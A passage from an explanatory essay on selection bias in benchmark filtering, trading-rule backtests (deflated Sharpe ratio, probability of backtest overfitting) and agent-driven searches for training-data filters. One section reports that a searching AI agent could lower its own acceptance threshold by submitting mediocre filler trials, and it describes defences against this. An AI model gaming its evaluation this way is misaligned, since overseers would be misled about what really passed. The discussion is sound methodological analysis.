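The same bias can occur when people write questions to fool a model. In the last two rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did about as well as guessing on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because the 18 models they tested included only two of the target models.

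On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, the four main screening models scored between 2.3% and 7.8%, and four models not used in screening scored between 3.2% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. The screening models score above zero because their answers vary between runs and because some correct multiple-choice answers were allowed during screening. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in screening, scored 8.5%, compared with 7.8% for o1, a screening model. We can't tell from these scores which model was better, because the margins of error are more than a point and nobody knows how much the screening lowered o1's score.

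### Why benchmark builders filter anyway

Easy questions provide little information for comparing models. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both get the same 900 right, and on the other 100, one gets 60 right and the other 40. Dropping the 900 doesn't change the 20-answer lead. It also doesn't weaken the evidence that the lead is more than luck, because the usual test for this uses only the questions on which the models differ. Experts then have to check the answer keys for 100 questions instead of 1,000. Harder questions were also needed because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, when Phan and colleagues built their exam.

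This argument justifies removing the questions that every screening model answers correctly. Humanity's Last Exam removed every exact-answer question that even one model got right, including those that would have shown which screening model was best. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a milder rule for a new benchmark, which accepts a question if at most three of five models solve it. This rule keeps some of the questions that separate the five models. It also lowers the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because more sound questions get through.

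### What the remedies can repair

Benchmark builders can fix the screening models and the pass rule in advance. Otherwise, as Phang and colleagues' unstable rankings show, someone can influence which model wins by picking the screening models after seeing the results, much as they could by picking among finished benchmarks. Fixing the rule prevents this bias but doesn't reduce the biases in the wrong-key calculation or the example with models A and B, because both already assume a fixed rule.

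Reducing the number of wrong keys requires better review, ideally by experts who work out their own answer before seeing the key or any model's answer. This blinding protects against bias towards either, but it is expensive. In the example with 1,000 submissions, reviewers would have to catch about 80% of the wrong keys that passed the filter to bring the share of wrong keys back to the original 5%, which would be hard to do in a five-minute check. Filtering first does reduce the reviewers' work, from 1,000 questions to 239.

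Model answers can still help decide which answer keys to check first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of four statistics exams in which researchers rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one exam. This method can't find wrong keys that match the models' answers, so the corrections tend to raise scores. Checking a random sample of the other questions would show how many such errors remain.

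Phang and colleagues advise against using the screening models to measure a filtered benchmark's difficulty. Scoring models from outside the filter is fairer, provided they do not share a pretrained network with a screening model. Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering with several different models, which may spread the disadvantage more evenly but would still favour items that people disagree about. Outside models also lose points when the answer key is wrong. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 80%, and a score well above that would suggest that the model had been exposed to the keys. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set of questions to detect this kind of overfitting. But those questions went through the same kind of screening, so a similar score on both sets would not show that the keys are right.

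An unfiltered random sample of the submissions can reveal both biases. In the example, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 wrong answer keys, enough for careful reviewers to estimate the original error rate to within about two percentage points. Models A and B would both score about 40% on the sample, whichever of them had screened the benchmark. The sample would be too small to distinguish two strong models whose scores differ by a point or two, so builders would still need the filtered questions to compare them.

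## Trading rules found by evolution and by language models

Someone searching for a trading rule has only one market history to test it on, whereas benchmark builders can commission new questions. The usual test is a backtest, which simulates what the rule would have earned on past prices. Backtests now take so little computation that a search can run millions of them on the same few decades of data.

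### Rules evolved on the S&P 500

In *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, Allen and Karjalainen (1999) used genetic programming to evolve rules for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The FOCUS team later used the same method to select particle decays. Each trading rule used past daily prices to determine whether to hold the index or earn interest on Treasury bills. It combined moving averages, recent highs and lows, and arithmetic and logical operations. Its score was its return minus that of buying and holding the index, after a cost of 0.25% for each purchase or sale.

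Each run used three consecutive periods:

1. In a training period of five years, it started from 500 random rules and bred new ones from those with better scores.
2. After each generation, it tried the best rule on a selection period, the next two years, and saved the rule if it beat the one saved before. It stopped after 50 generations, or after 25 without an improvement.
3. It applied the saved rule to the test period, which covered all the remaining years up to 1995.

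A run could use the selection period about 50 times, so the saved rule's score on that period was biased upwards. The search did not use the test period. Allen and Karjalainen also used ten starting dates, from 1929 to 1974, so that the result would not depend on one choice of years. Ten runs from each date produced 89 rules in total.

On average, these rules earned 2.05 percentage points a year less than buying and holding. They trailed on average for nine of the ten starting dates, and only 17 of the 89 rules beat buying and holding. The ten results are not independent, because the test periods all ended in 1995 and overlap heavily. The data also left out dividends, which made the rules look better relative to buying and holding, because the rules held the index on only 57% of days.

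*Using Genetic Algorithms to Find Technical Trading Rules* (Allen and Karjalainen, 1995), an earlier version of the study, trained rules on the years 1963–69 alone, tested them on 1970–1989, and reported positive excess returns after costs. In the 1999 version, rules trained on almost the same years, 1964–70, fell behind by 3.86 points a year between 1971 and 1995. Both results can be right because the tests cover different years, but readers of the first version couldn't tell how much its result depended on the dates.

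The evolved rules found a real pattern. For 36 of the 89 rules, the index returned significantly more on days when the rule held it than on other days. However, the test assumed that trades happened at the same closing price used to calculate the signals, which is hardly possible in practice. When Allen and Karjalainen delayed the trades of the best rules by one day, the average difference in daily return fell from 0.07% to 0.02%. The pattern was mostly a known tendency of the index to keep moving in the same direction for a short time.

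A later comment, *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets*, found that such rules look better after adjusting for their lower risk, but still not significantly better than holding the index. Evolved rules did well in currency markets in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?* (Neely, Weller and Dittmar, 1997), which reported excess returns on unseen data for all six exchange rates tested. However, *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market* (Neely and Weller, 1999) found that the profits of rules evolved to trade within the day disappeared after realistic costs.

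### Why finance corrects for the number of trials

Allen and Karjalainen could set aside at least 15 years for each test. Investors often have much less data, and *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons why they can't rely on a holdout. Market data are public, so a researcher has probably used the holdout already, or at least remembers which years had a crash. A short holdout proves little, but lengthening it takes data away from the search, often the most recent and relevant years.

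Bailey and colleagues also object that holdout testing doesn't account for the number of trials. That number matters only if the researcher uses the holdout to help choose the winning rule. If the researcher fixes one rule first and tests it on the holdout once, the number of earlier trials doesn't bias the result, as the simulation with strategies on pure noise showed. But an investor reading someone else's backtest usually can't check how many times the holdout was used.

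Most corrections start from the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, usually stated per year. Many investors halve any Sharpe ratio from a backtest. *Backtesting* replaces this rule of thumb with a calculation. It converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio, the number of standard errors by which the average return exceeds zero, and requires a higher t-ratio when the researcher has run more tests. With Y years of data, the t-ratio is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times √Y.

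Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a rule that opens a position on a fixed day of each month. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Without a correction for the other 8,799 versions, a statistical test gave a probability of less than 1% that the best version's true ratio was below zero.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, compare the winner with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would reach by luck. That threshold is

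SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

N is the number of trials, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), and e is about 2.718. The bracket gives the average maximum of N independent draws, in standard deviations. It is more precise than the upper limit √(2 ln N). For 102 trials, the bracket is 2.54 and the upper limit is 3.04. Multiplying the bracket by √V, the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, converts it into a Sharpe ratio.

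The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then measures how clearly the winner beats the threshold:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + ((k − 1)/4)·SR²) ).

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per observation, for example per day, and SR₀ must be in the same unit. T is the number of observations. The denominator corrects for returns that don't follow a bell curve, using their skewness s (negative if large losses are more common than large gains) and kurtosis k (3 for a bell curve, higher if extreme returns are more common). Φ converts the result into a probability. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would do this well only 5% of the time, not that the strategy has a 95% chance of being good.

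*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. It was the best of 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5, which sets the threshold at 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.90, below the usual cutoff of 0.95. If the returns were normally distributed, it would be 0.94.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

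The second measure asks whether the winner in one part of the data also does well in the rest. Bailey and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Make a table of returns with one row for each day and one column for each strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16, keeping the days within each block in order.
3. Choose 8 of the 16 blocks as the training half and use the other 8 as the test half. Do this in every possible way, which gives 12,870 combinations.
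4. For each combination, find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the training half and see where it ranks among all the strategies in the test half.
5. Calculate the share of combinations in which it ranks at or below the median. This is the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

Four blocks A, B, C and D would give six combinations: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Each half serves once for training and once for testing, so differences between the halves cancel out. If the PBO is about 50%, picking the winner is no better than picking a strategy at random. For the monthly rule on random prices, the PBO was 55%. When Bailey and colleagues added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best version had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

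The estimate requires every trial the researcher ran. Someone can lower it by leaving out failures or by adding strategies that were bound to fail. It can also be high when all the strategies are good and perform equally well, because the winner's rank then depends on chance.

Bailey and colleagues say that when a search is guided, meaning it uses earlier results to decide what to try next, researchers should enter only its final outcome in the table. This makes the method awkward for evolved rules, because each run provides a single column and the researcher has to repeat the whole search many times to get enough columns to rank. They also warn against using the PBO as the score of a search, because the search would then overfit the PBO.

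### An agent with a ledger of its trials

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied both measures to a search by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. The model assembled each strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools add measurements (such as the price trend over the past year), combine them, and turn the result into a portfolio. The system returned an error for any invalid call. Every backtest went through the same program, which recorded it in a ledger, so the model could not run a trial without it being counted.

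The agent saw results only from the design window, 2017–2021, and not from the evaluation window, 2022–2025. At any time, the strategies could trade only the 200 stocks with the highest recent trading volume from a list of 453 large American stocks. The simulation charged commissions, spreads and borrowing fees, and large orders moved the price against the strategies.

The agent proposed 100 strategies, prompted by a rotating list of 20 ideas, and 99 were valid. A few reference strategies brought the ledger to 102 trials. The best strategy was a contrarian rule that chose new stocks each month based on recent price moves and unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the design window was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts.

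Gençay reports a threshold of 1.21. The expected maximum of 102 independent trials is 2.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios must have been about 1.21/2.54 = 0.48. Luck alone would give independent strategies a standard deviation of about 1/√5 = 0.45 over five years. The winner's Sharpe ratio exceeded the threshold by 0.48, so for roughly normal returns the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is close to Φ(0.48 × √5) = Φ(1.07) = 0.86. To reach a DSR of 0.95, the winner would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95.

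The table shows how the verdict on the same backtest would change with the number of trials if the dispersion stayed the same.

| Trials counted | Bracket | Threshold | DSR of a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 22 | 1.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 102 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.84 | 0.37 |

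The threshold for 10,000 trials is about 1.5 times that for 102. The row for 22 trials matters because the agent's strategies used only 22 different combinations of measurements. If each combination had been counted once, the winner would have narrowly passed. Gençay counted every strategy, including duplicates, which is stricter. The formula is also strict because it assumes that the average trial breaks even, whereas most of the agent's strategies lost money.

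Results in the evaluation window supported the stricter verdict: the rule's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.80 to 1.14. The rule earned 4.7% in four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The PBO was only 0.01 and so gave no indication of this weak performance. It was low because the rule reliably ranked above the agent's other strategies, most of which were losing money. The PBO was more useful in another experiment, on 39 funds that track shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. There it was 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 in the design window to −0.23 afterwards.

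Gençay repeated the search for stock strategies with a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It searched more widely than the first, producing 80 valid strategies with 39 combinations of measurements. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design window and −0.33 afterwards, with a DSR of 0.18.

Five shorter runs with GPT-4.1, of 18 trials each, gave a less clear-cut result. All five arrived at the same kind of strategy, which trades when prices become unusually volatile. Each made money in the evaluation window, with a Sharpe ratio between 0.59 and 0.70, about the same as holding the stocks, but none had a DSR above 0.29. The runs' agreement adds little evidence because they used the same model and prices. The strategy may still work despite the low DSRs, but four years of returns are too few to tell.

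This is one author's study of one system, and more capable models than these two have since been released. The agent could use only measurements based on prices and trading volume. The stock list also consisted mostly of companies that had survived, and only eight left the market during the study. Gençay argues that this makes the strategies look better than they are, so their failure is more convincing. It should especially help a contrarian rule, because the list leaves out some fallen stocks that the rule would have bought and that never recovered.

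### A rule that saw tomorrow's return

Gençay also deliberately built a look-ahead strategy by hand, using a measurement equal to the next day's return. The system contained this measurement, but the agent could not select it. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design window and 51.5 in the evaluation window. Its DSR was 1.00, and it passed the PBO test.

Neither correction could have caught the leak, because both test whether a good result could be luck, and this one was not. The holdout didn't expose the leak either because it contained the same leak, just as the fresh messages still contained the header label that the spam filter read.

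Most leaks are harder to spot than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 35. The evolved S&P 500 rules, for example, traded at the same closing price from which they calculated their signals. A strategy that does this may gain only a little and look plausible. Gençay guarded against leaks by leaving future data out of the tools and carrying out each trade a day after its signal.

This protection covers the measurements but not the language model. The training data for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 probably included text about part of the evaluation window, and may have included information about which kinds of strategy did well in it. That would have given the agent an unfair advantage, but the agent still failed.

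### A single rule chosen in advance

When a researcher tests one preregistered rule, there is no selection to correct for. The threshold formula doesn't work for N = 1, so the threshold is set to zero. A Sharpe ratio of 0.74 over five years is then enough for a DSR of 0.95, while the agent's 102 trials raise the required Sharpe ratio to 1.95.

Gençay entered two rules of this kind. The first, a trading signal specified before any results were available, had a Sharpe ratio on the 39 funds of 0.34 in the design window (2007–2016) and −0.15 in the evaluation window (2017–2025). The second was the set of weekly rules for entering and leaving the market that Gençay actually traded with. Gençay rebuilt it inside the test system and checked that every entry and exit condition matched the original before looking at its performance. On a gold fund, it made 34% in the design window and lost 13% in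 the evaluation window, during which holding gold returned 257%.

Even with no penalty for other trials, the trading system's score in the design window was only 0.85. That may be too high, because Gençay describes those years as the system's "development decade", and any versions tried and dropped along the way would also be trials. A ledger can record everything an agent does, but not what the agent's author had already learned from the same prices. Allen and Karjalainen had a similar worry about their building blocks, which came from rules that traders already used. They chose simple rules that had been in use for decades, but traders may have kept using them because the rules had worked on the same data. A language model that proposes a well-known strategy also benefits from other people's uncounted trials.

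### How many years a test needs

A strategy can be good and still fail all these tests. If its true Sharpe ratio is 0.6, it needs (2/0.6)² ≈ 11 years of data for its t-ratio to average 2, and even then it would miss significance about half the time. It needs about 22 years for an 80% chance of passing a 5% test. In a four-year window like the one for Gençay's stock strategies, its chance of passing is about 22%. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list ignoring statistical power as one of five common errors in using Sharpe ratios.

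In Gençay's nine-year test on the 39 funds, holding the American share index passed with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85, and holding all the funds passed with 0.71. A well-documented strategy that follows price trends earned 55% but did not pass, because its Sharpe ratio of 0.49 gives a t-ratio of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights earned 23%, so a profit on unseen data is by itself weak evidence that a strategy works.

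The agent experiments are good evidence that a search can produce an impressive backtest from a strategy with little real edge. But by the same arithmetic, their tests would have missed most moderately good strategies, so they are only weak evidence that language models can't find such strategies.

### When the threshold is part of the search

Whereas these experiments applied the correction after the search, Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied it during the search. After each trial, the system recalculated the threshold from the ledger and accepted a new strategy only if it beat both the threshold and the best strategy so far. At the end, the system checked the winner against the final threshold. If the winner failed, the system reported finding no strategy it could certify.

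A search can lower this threshold by adding mediocre trials. Suppose the ledger contains 20 trials with a dispersion of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.95. Adding 80 strategies with exactly average scores raises the bracket from 1.90 to 2.53 but reduces the dispersion from 0.5 to 0.22. The threshold falls to 0.55, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 now passes. The agent can cause this without intending to cheat, by repeatedly proposing similar, unremarkable strategies.

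Gençay tested two defences. One sets a minimum for the dispersion before the search begins, and the other never lets the threshold fall below its highest value so far. Under the second, an agent that already has a good candidate still benefits more from submitting harmless filler than from exploring, because a very good or very bad trial could raise the threshold permanently.

Of 37 searches with the threshold built in, 36 returned no certifiable discovery, while all 16 searches without it returned a strategy. In every version of the experiment, the confidence interval for performance on unseen data included zero, so there is no sign that the threshold changed the quality of what the searches found. Stopping the search once the threshold had stayed above the best result for a while led to the same outcome after 8 or 9 trials instead of 100.

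The follow-up also shows how uncertain N is. A hundred strategies from these searches behaved like only 6 to 8 independent ones. If the same were true of the first study and the dispersion stayed at 0.48, its threshold would drop from 1.21 to about 0.66. The contrarian rule would then pass with a DSR of 0.99, leaving the evaluation window as the only warning.

### What published trading studies report

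Reported profits shrink in other re-evaluations too. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested published strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell, using two decades of data and more than a hundred securities. Most of their advantage disappeared.

The original tests are often short. In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, using hypotheses and an analysis script fixed in advance. Seventy-five of the papers contained a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and 51% of the 75 papers deducted no trading costs. Thirteen papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. Over 12 months, the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average.

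Only seven of the 75 papers corrected a result for the number of trials. Another 23, more than Zhang had predicted, reported a count, but 13 of these counted repeated runs of one strategy with different random seeds. Such runs show how much a result varies, not how many strategies the researchers tried. Language models classified the papers for the audit, though a script checked that every quotation they gave as evidence was in the paper. Zhang also sells research tools in this field, and a companion paper, *Hard to Fool* (2026), describes a system that records every trial, preregisters each hypothesis and uses its holdout once.

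Leakage through the language model's memory was even less well controlled. In 51 of the papers, the test period was not known to come after the model's training data ended, so the model might have read about the prices it was supposed to predict. Fifty of those papers had no safeguard against this leakage. Testing a strategy on live prices rules it out, because those prices come after the training data, but only six of the 75 papers did so.

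## Programs that search for filters for training data

A backtest takes seconds, but fully testing a filter for training data requires training a language model on whatever the filter keeps. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a standard training run on an H100 chip takes 26 hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 3,700 hours for one with 7 billion. Developers filter web documents before a model's initial training (pre-training). They also filter trajectories, which are recordings of AI agents at work, and fine-tune a model to imitate the recorded steps.

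A search over hundreds of filters therefore needs a proxy score, which takes little compute and which the search optimises in place of the outcome that matters. Such a search can run without the final benchmark, so researchers can withhold the benchmark until the end, though some do not.

### Searches that use the final benchmark

DataComp-LM gives every team the same pool of web text and the same training procedure, so only the choice of data differs. Its main score, CORE, averages a model's accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. DataComp-LM uses these tasks because they give steady results even for small models.

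The team then used these scores to choose its own filter. Of the seven kinds it compared, a simple text classifier scored highest. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave a CORE score of 0.410, compared with 0.398 for the top 15% and 0.387 for the top 20%. Across all 53 of the project's tasks, however, 15% was marginally ahead of 10% (0.215 against 0.214), so the best threshold depended on the evaluation criterion. The team says it could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary between training runs, so it is unclear how much of the winning filter's lead was luck. It did check two benchmarks for leakage, and scores did not fall when it removed passages that overlapped with their test questions.

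Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had coding agents do this kind of search. Each agent picks 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. It sees the model's scores on eight benchmarks after every training run, and its result is its best average score in ten attempts. Ten random selections averaged 31.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best scored 32.5. The best of ten independent draws should lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or at 32.4, through luck alone.

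Kang and colleagues compare the agents with the best random selection as well as the average one, which removes most of this luck. The strongest agent averaged 33.7 over three sessions, 1.2 points above the best random selection. That lead may include overfitting to the eight benchmarks, and measuring how much would require testing on others. An audit before each training run checks for copied test questions, but it can't detect a selection that merely suits the style of those tests.

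A holdout loses its purpose if the agent receives its scores. In *CaliMem* (Li, Li et al., 2026), the agent never sees the test data but receives the test score after each training run. The reported result is the best of 10 or 15 such scores, each from a single run. This inflates the agents' lead over training on all the data, which did not get 15 attempts. The comparison between two versions of the agent is sounder because both had the same number of attempts. The version that had to predict each result beforehand won 29 of 30 comparisons on biological data.

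Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CurateEvo*, trained models during the search but kept the final benchmarks out of it. They set aside 10% of their recorded agent runs as development data. A language model rewrote the filtering code after reading the development tasks that the newly trained model had failed. The team then tested the result on the three final benchmarks and beat earlier methods by about three points on average. The search lasted only three rounds, which limited how much luck could affect the selection.

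### MetaCurate: a filter that evolves without training runs

*MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) removed model training from the search. Its main pool contained 4,286 recordings of DeepSeek V4 Pro trying to fix software bugs, and the aim was to select the best 1,000 for fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Keeping only successful runs is a crude filter, because a successful run can include many wasted steps and a failed one can contain a sound diagnosis.

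The filter is a small program in three files. The first contains fixed rules, such as a check for edits that the agent never tested. The second is a rubric whose criteria a language model scores from −2 to +2. The third combines these results into a score between 0 and 100. In the main experiment, the search started from a nearly blank filter that rated runs only on their value as training data.

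The researchers score a candidate filter by how often it agrees with a judge, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. The judge compares two runs and picks the one it predicts a model would learn more from. It compares each pair in both orders, and the pair counts only if the judge picks the same run both times. A filter gets 1 for each pair in which it gives the preferred run the higher score, ½ for a tie, and 0 otherwise. The average is the filter's concordance. Random scores would give a concordance of about 0.5.

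A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, proposes the revisions. It works from one set of runs, while a separate set determines which revisions survive:

| Data | What the proposing model sees | Role in accepting a revision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 exploration runs | The runs, the judge's choices and its reasons | Early screening only |
| 220 selection runs | Only total counts from past comparisons | Decides |
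| 220 test runs | Nothing | None |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nothing | None |

To compare a revision with the current filter, the system counts the selection pairs that only the revision orders correctly and those that only the current filter does. If the two filters were equally good, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either one. The revision must win by about two standard deviations, or by more when a round has several candidates, and must win again after the language model rescores the runs.

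Kim and colleagues warn that this test does not guarantee an error rate for the whole search. It reuses the same pairs in every round, and the pairs are not independent. The 5,674 pairs come from only 220 runs, so each run appears in about 52 pairs, and one unusual run can affect many comparisons. Even with independent pairs, a 2.3% risk of false acceptance per round would give a 24% chance of at least one in 12 rounds of useless revisions, before the rescoring.

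### Did the filter overfit?

Kim and colleagues took four filters from one search, measured their concordance on the test runs, and trained a model on the 1,000 runs that each filter ranked highest:

| Filter | Concordance, selection runs | Concordance, test runs | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 0.845 | 0.830 | 62.4 ± 1.2% |
| Round 6 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 62.0 ± 0.8% |
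| Round 9 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 63.3 ± 0.5% |
| Final | 0.912 | 0.896 | 64.0 ± 0.7% |

After round 3, concordance rose by 0.067 on the selection runs and by 0.066 on the test runs. Overfitting to the selection runs would have produced a larger rise on those runs, so the similar gains are good evidence against it in the later rounds. Any earlier overfitting is probably small, since the gap between the selection and test runs at round 3 was only 0.015.

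However, the same judge labelled both sets, so a filter that had adapted to the judge's peculiar preferences would have improved equally on both. The researchers compared Luna with three other models, and any two of the four agreed on 90% to 96% of the pairs on which both gave consistent answers. The preferences are therefore not peculiar to Luna, although all four models could be wrong in the same way about what makes good training data.

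SWE-bench Verified can test that possibility, because it measures whether the trained model fixes bugs. The rise from 62.4% to 64.0% is in the right direction, but it is weak evidence. It is only about two standard errors, and the margins come from testing each trained model three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs. If concordance had nothing to do with the benchmark, the two rankings of the four filters would still agree at least this well in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 17% of the time. Also, most of the gain in concordance came after round 9, but the largest gain on the benchmark came between rounds 6 and 9.

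Kim and colleagues also selected among search settings. They ran the method from the blank filter and from a handwritten one, and kept the best-performing setting for each. The two settings differed in the number of rounds, the number of exploration runs and the penalty for complexity. The researchers don't say how many settings they tried or which score they used to choose between them. If they used concordance on the selection runs, the 0.912 is somewhat too high, but the test figure is unaffected. If they used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark influenced the result even though neither the proposing model nor the acceptance rule had access to it.

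The comparison with other filters is more persuasive. On the first pool, the evolved filter scored 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for random selection and 63.1% for handwritten rules. On a second pool of 17,220 runs, it scored 56.5%, compared with 52.9% for random selection and 54.8% for the best rival. The runs it selected from the first pool also helped a model three times as large, which solved 74.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% after training on the random selection. The filter's lead over the best rival is only about one standard error on either pool, so the evidence that it beats random selection is much stronger than the evidence that it beats simple rules.

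Concordance is only a rough guide to the final score. The search that started from the handwritten filter reached a slightly higher concordance, 0.916, but its selections gave lower benchmark scores on both pools. The advantage of concordance is its lower cost, which let the researchers evaluate 45 candidates for less than a third of the roughly $659 they spent on three with their version of CurateEvo.

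### AutoData: 1,200 programs and a small model

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) kept model training in the search but used a small model. The task was to choose 2.6% of ClimbMix, a pool of 553 million web documents that its makers had already filtered. Three language models each wrote 200 selection programs for each of two searches, or 1,200 in total. The programs could use a document's length, the variety of its wording, its topic and format, and its perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a reference model to predict.

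To score a program, the system trained a model with 125 million parameters on a sample of the documents the program selected. It repeated the training with four random seeds to reduce noise, and each run took about ten minutes. One search used CORE as its score, and the other used bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of held-out text, where lower is better.

The winning programs do more than apply a threshold. The winner on bits per byte takes a third of its documents at random, then fills the remaining places by forming groups of three and choosing one document from each using a noisy score. The score rewards low perplexity more when the wording is also varied, which stops repetitive boilerplate from being chosen. The CORE winner takes half of its documents at random and favours documents stored near other high-scoring ones. That preference may depend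 on how ClimbMix orders its files and could be useless on another collection.

During the search, the winners beat random selection by 5.6 standard deviations on bits per byte and 7.3 on CORE. Each was the best of 600 programs, so luck could produce a lead of about 3.6 standard deviations (σ√(2 ln N), with N = 600). If the candidates' scores were about as noisy as those of random selection, luck alone does not explain the winners' lead.

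### Which AutoData results are independent of the search?

The CORE search and the final CORE scores use the same 22 tasks. Retraining the models removes the luck of particular training runs, but not overfitting to those tasks. The bits-per-byte search has the same problem, because its final score uses the same held-out text that guided the search. The independent results are the CORE scores of the program found with bits per byte and the bits per byte of the program found with CORE.

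Meng and colleagues trained larger models on both selections, three times for each size. The table shows the improvement over random selection in thousandths, and negative values mean random selection did better.

| Model size (parameters) | Bits per byte, program searched on it | Bits per byte, program searched on CORE | CORE, program searched on it | CORE, program searched on bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
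| 125 million | 0.9 | −4.5 | 10.1 | −0.4 |
| 286 million | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 16.5 |
| 537 million | 0.4 | 1.5 | −4.4 | −9.4 |
| 897 million | −0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion | −1.0 | −0.9 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

The program whose search used bits per byte had a small advantage at 125 million parameters, which shrank and then disappeared as the models grew. The paper reports that AutoData had the best bits per byte up to 897 million parameters, but at that size only the program whose search used CORE did. This second program provides the best independent evidence because its search never used bits per byte. It beat random selection on that measure at three model sizes but did clearly worse at 125 million.

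On CORE, the average gain over the five sizes was 4.5 thousandths for the program found by searching on CORE and 2.3 thousandths for the other program. Overfitting to the 22 tasks could explain this difference, but so could chance, since it is only about one standard error. Meng and colleagues report that none of the gains on CORE was statistically significant.

The fading advantage on bits per byte shows that a program can suit small models without suiting large ones, even if no test data leaks into the search. In DataComp-LM, ten datasets' scores on the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with their scores on 7-billion-parameter models. That is enough to separate good datasets from bad ones, but the AutoData winner's initial lead on bits per byte was only about 0.1%. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that even minor changes to small models' training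 settings, particularly the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the model), can change which dataset comes out ahead.

In a side experiment, AutoData repeated its search with different sets of features and concluded that labels written by a language model were the most useful, because the best program using only those labels beat random selection by 2.1 standard deviations. The best program from the search with all the features beat it by only 1.7. But that search could have found the same program, so the ranking of feature sets probably reflects luck in the search.

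### What overfitting would look like

MetaCurate's search showed no sign of improving its own score at the expense of the withheld benchmark. However, at 125 million parameters, the size of AutoData's proxy model, the winning program from AutoData's search on CORE raised CORE but gave clearly worse bits per byte than random selection. This may not be overfitting, because the held-out text comes from ClimbMix, and a model trained on a different mix of documents may predict that text less well but do better on other tasks. The same program beat random selection on bits per byte at the next three model sizes.

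The breadth of the proxies probably helped limit overfitting. A rule that exploits a single odd run affects about 1% of MetaCurate's selection pairs, and one task makes up less than 5% of CORE. Withholding the benchmark also prevented the search from selecting filters for lucky benchmark scores. But both searches tried at most a few hundred candidates per run, and a longer search might find more to exploit.

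The evidence of overfitting would be clearer if the gap between selection runs and test runs widened from round to round, or if scores on a withheld benchmark kept falling as the proxy rose. Benchmark scores could fall even if concordance did not drop on new runs, for instance because the judge's preferences were wrong or because the proxy stopped tracking the true score near its ceiling. Researchers would have to repeat both the search and the training to distinguish such a fall from noise.

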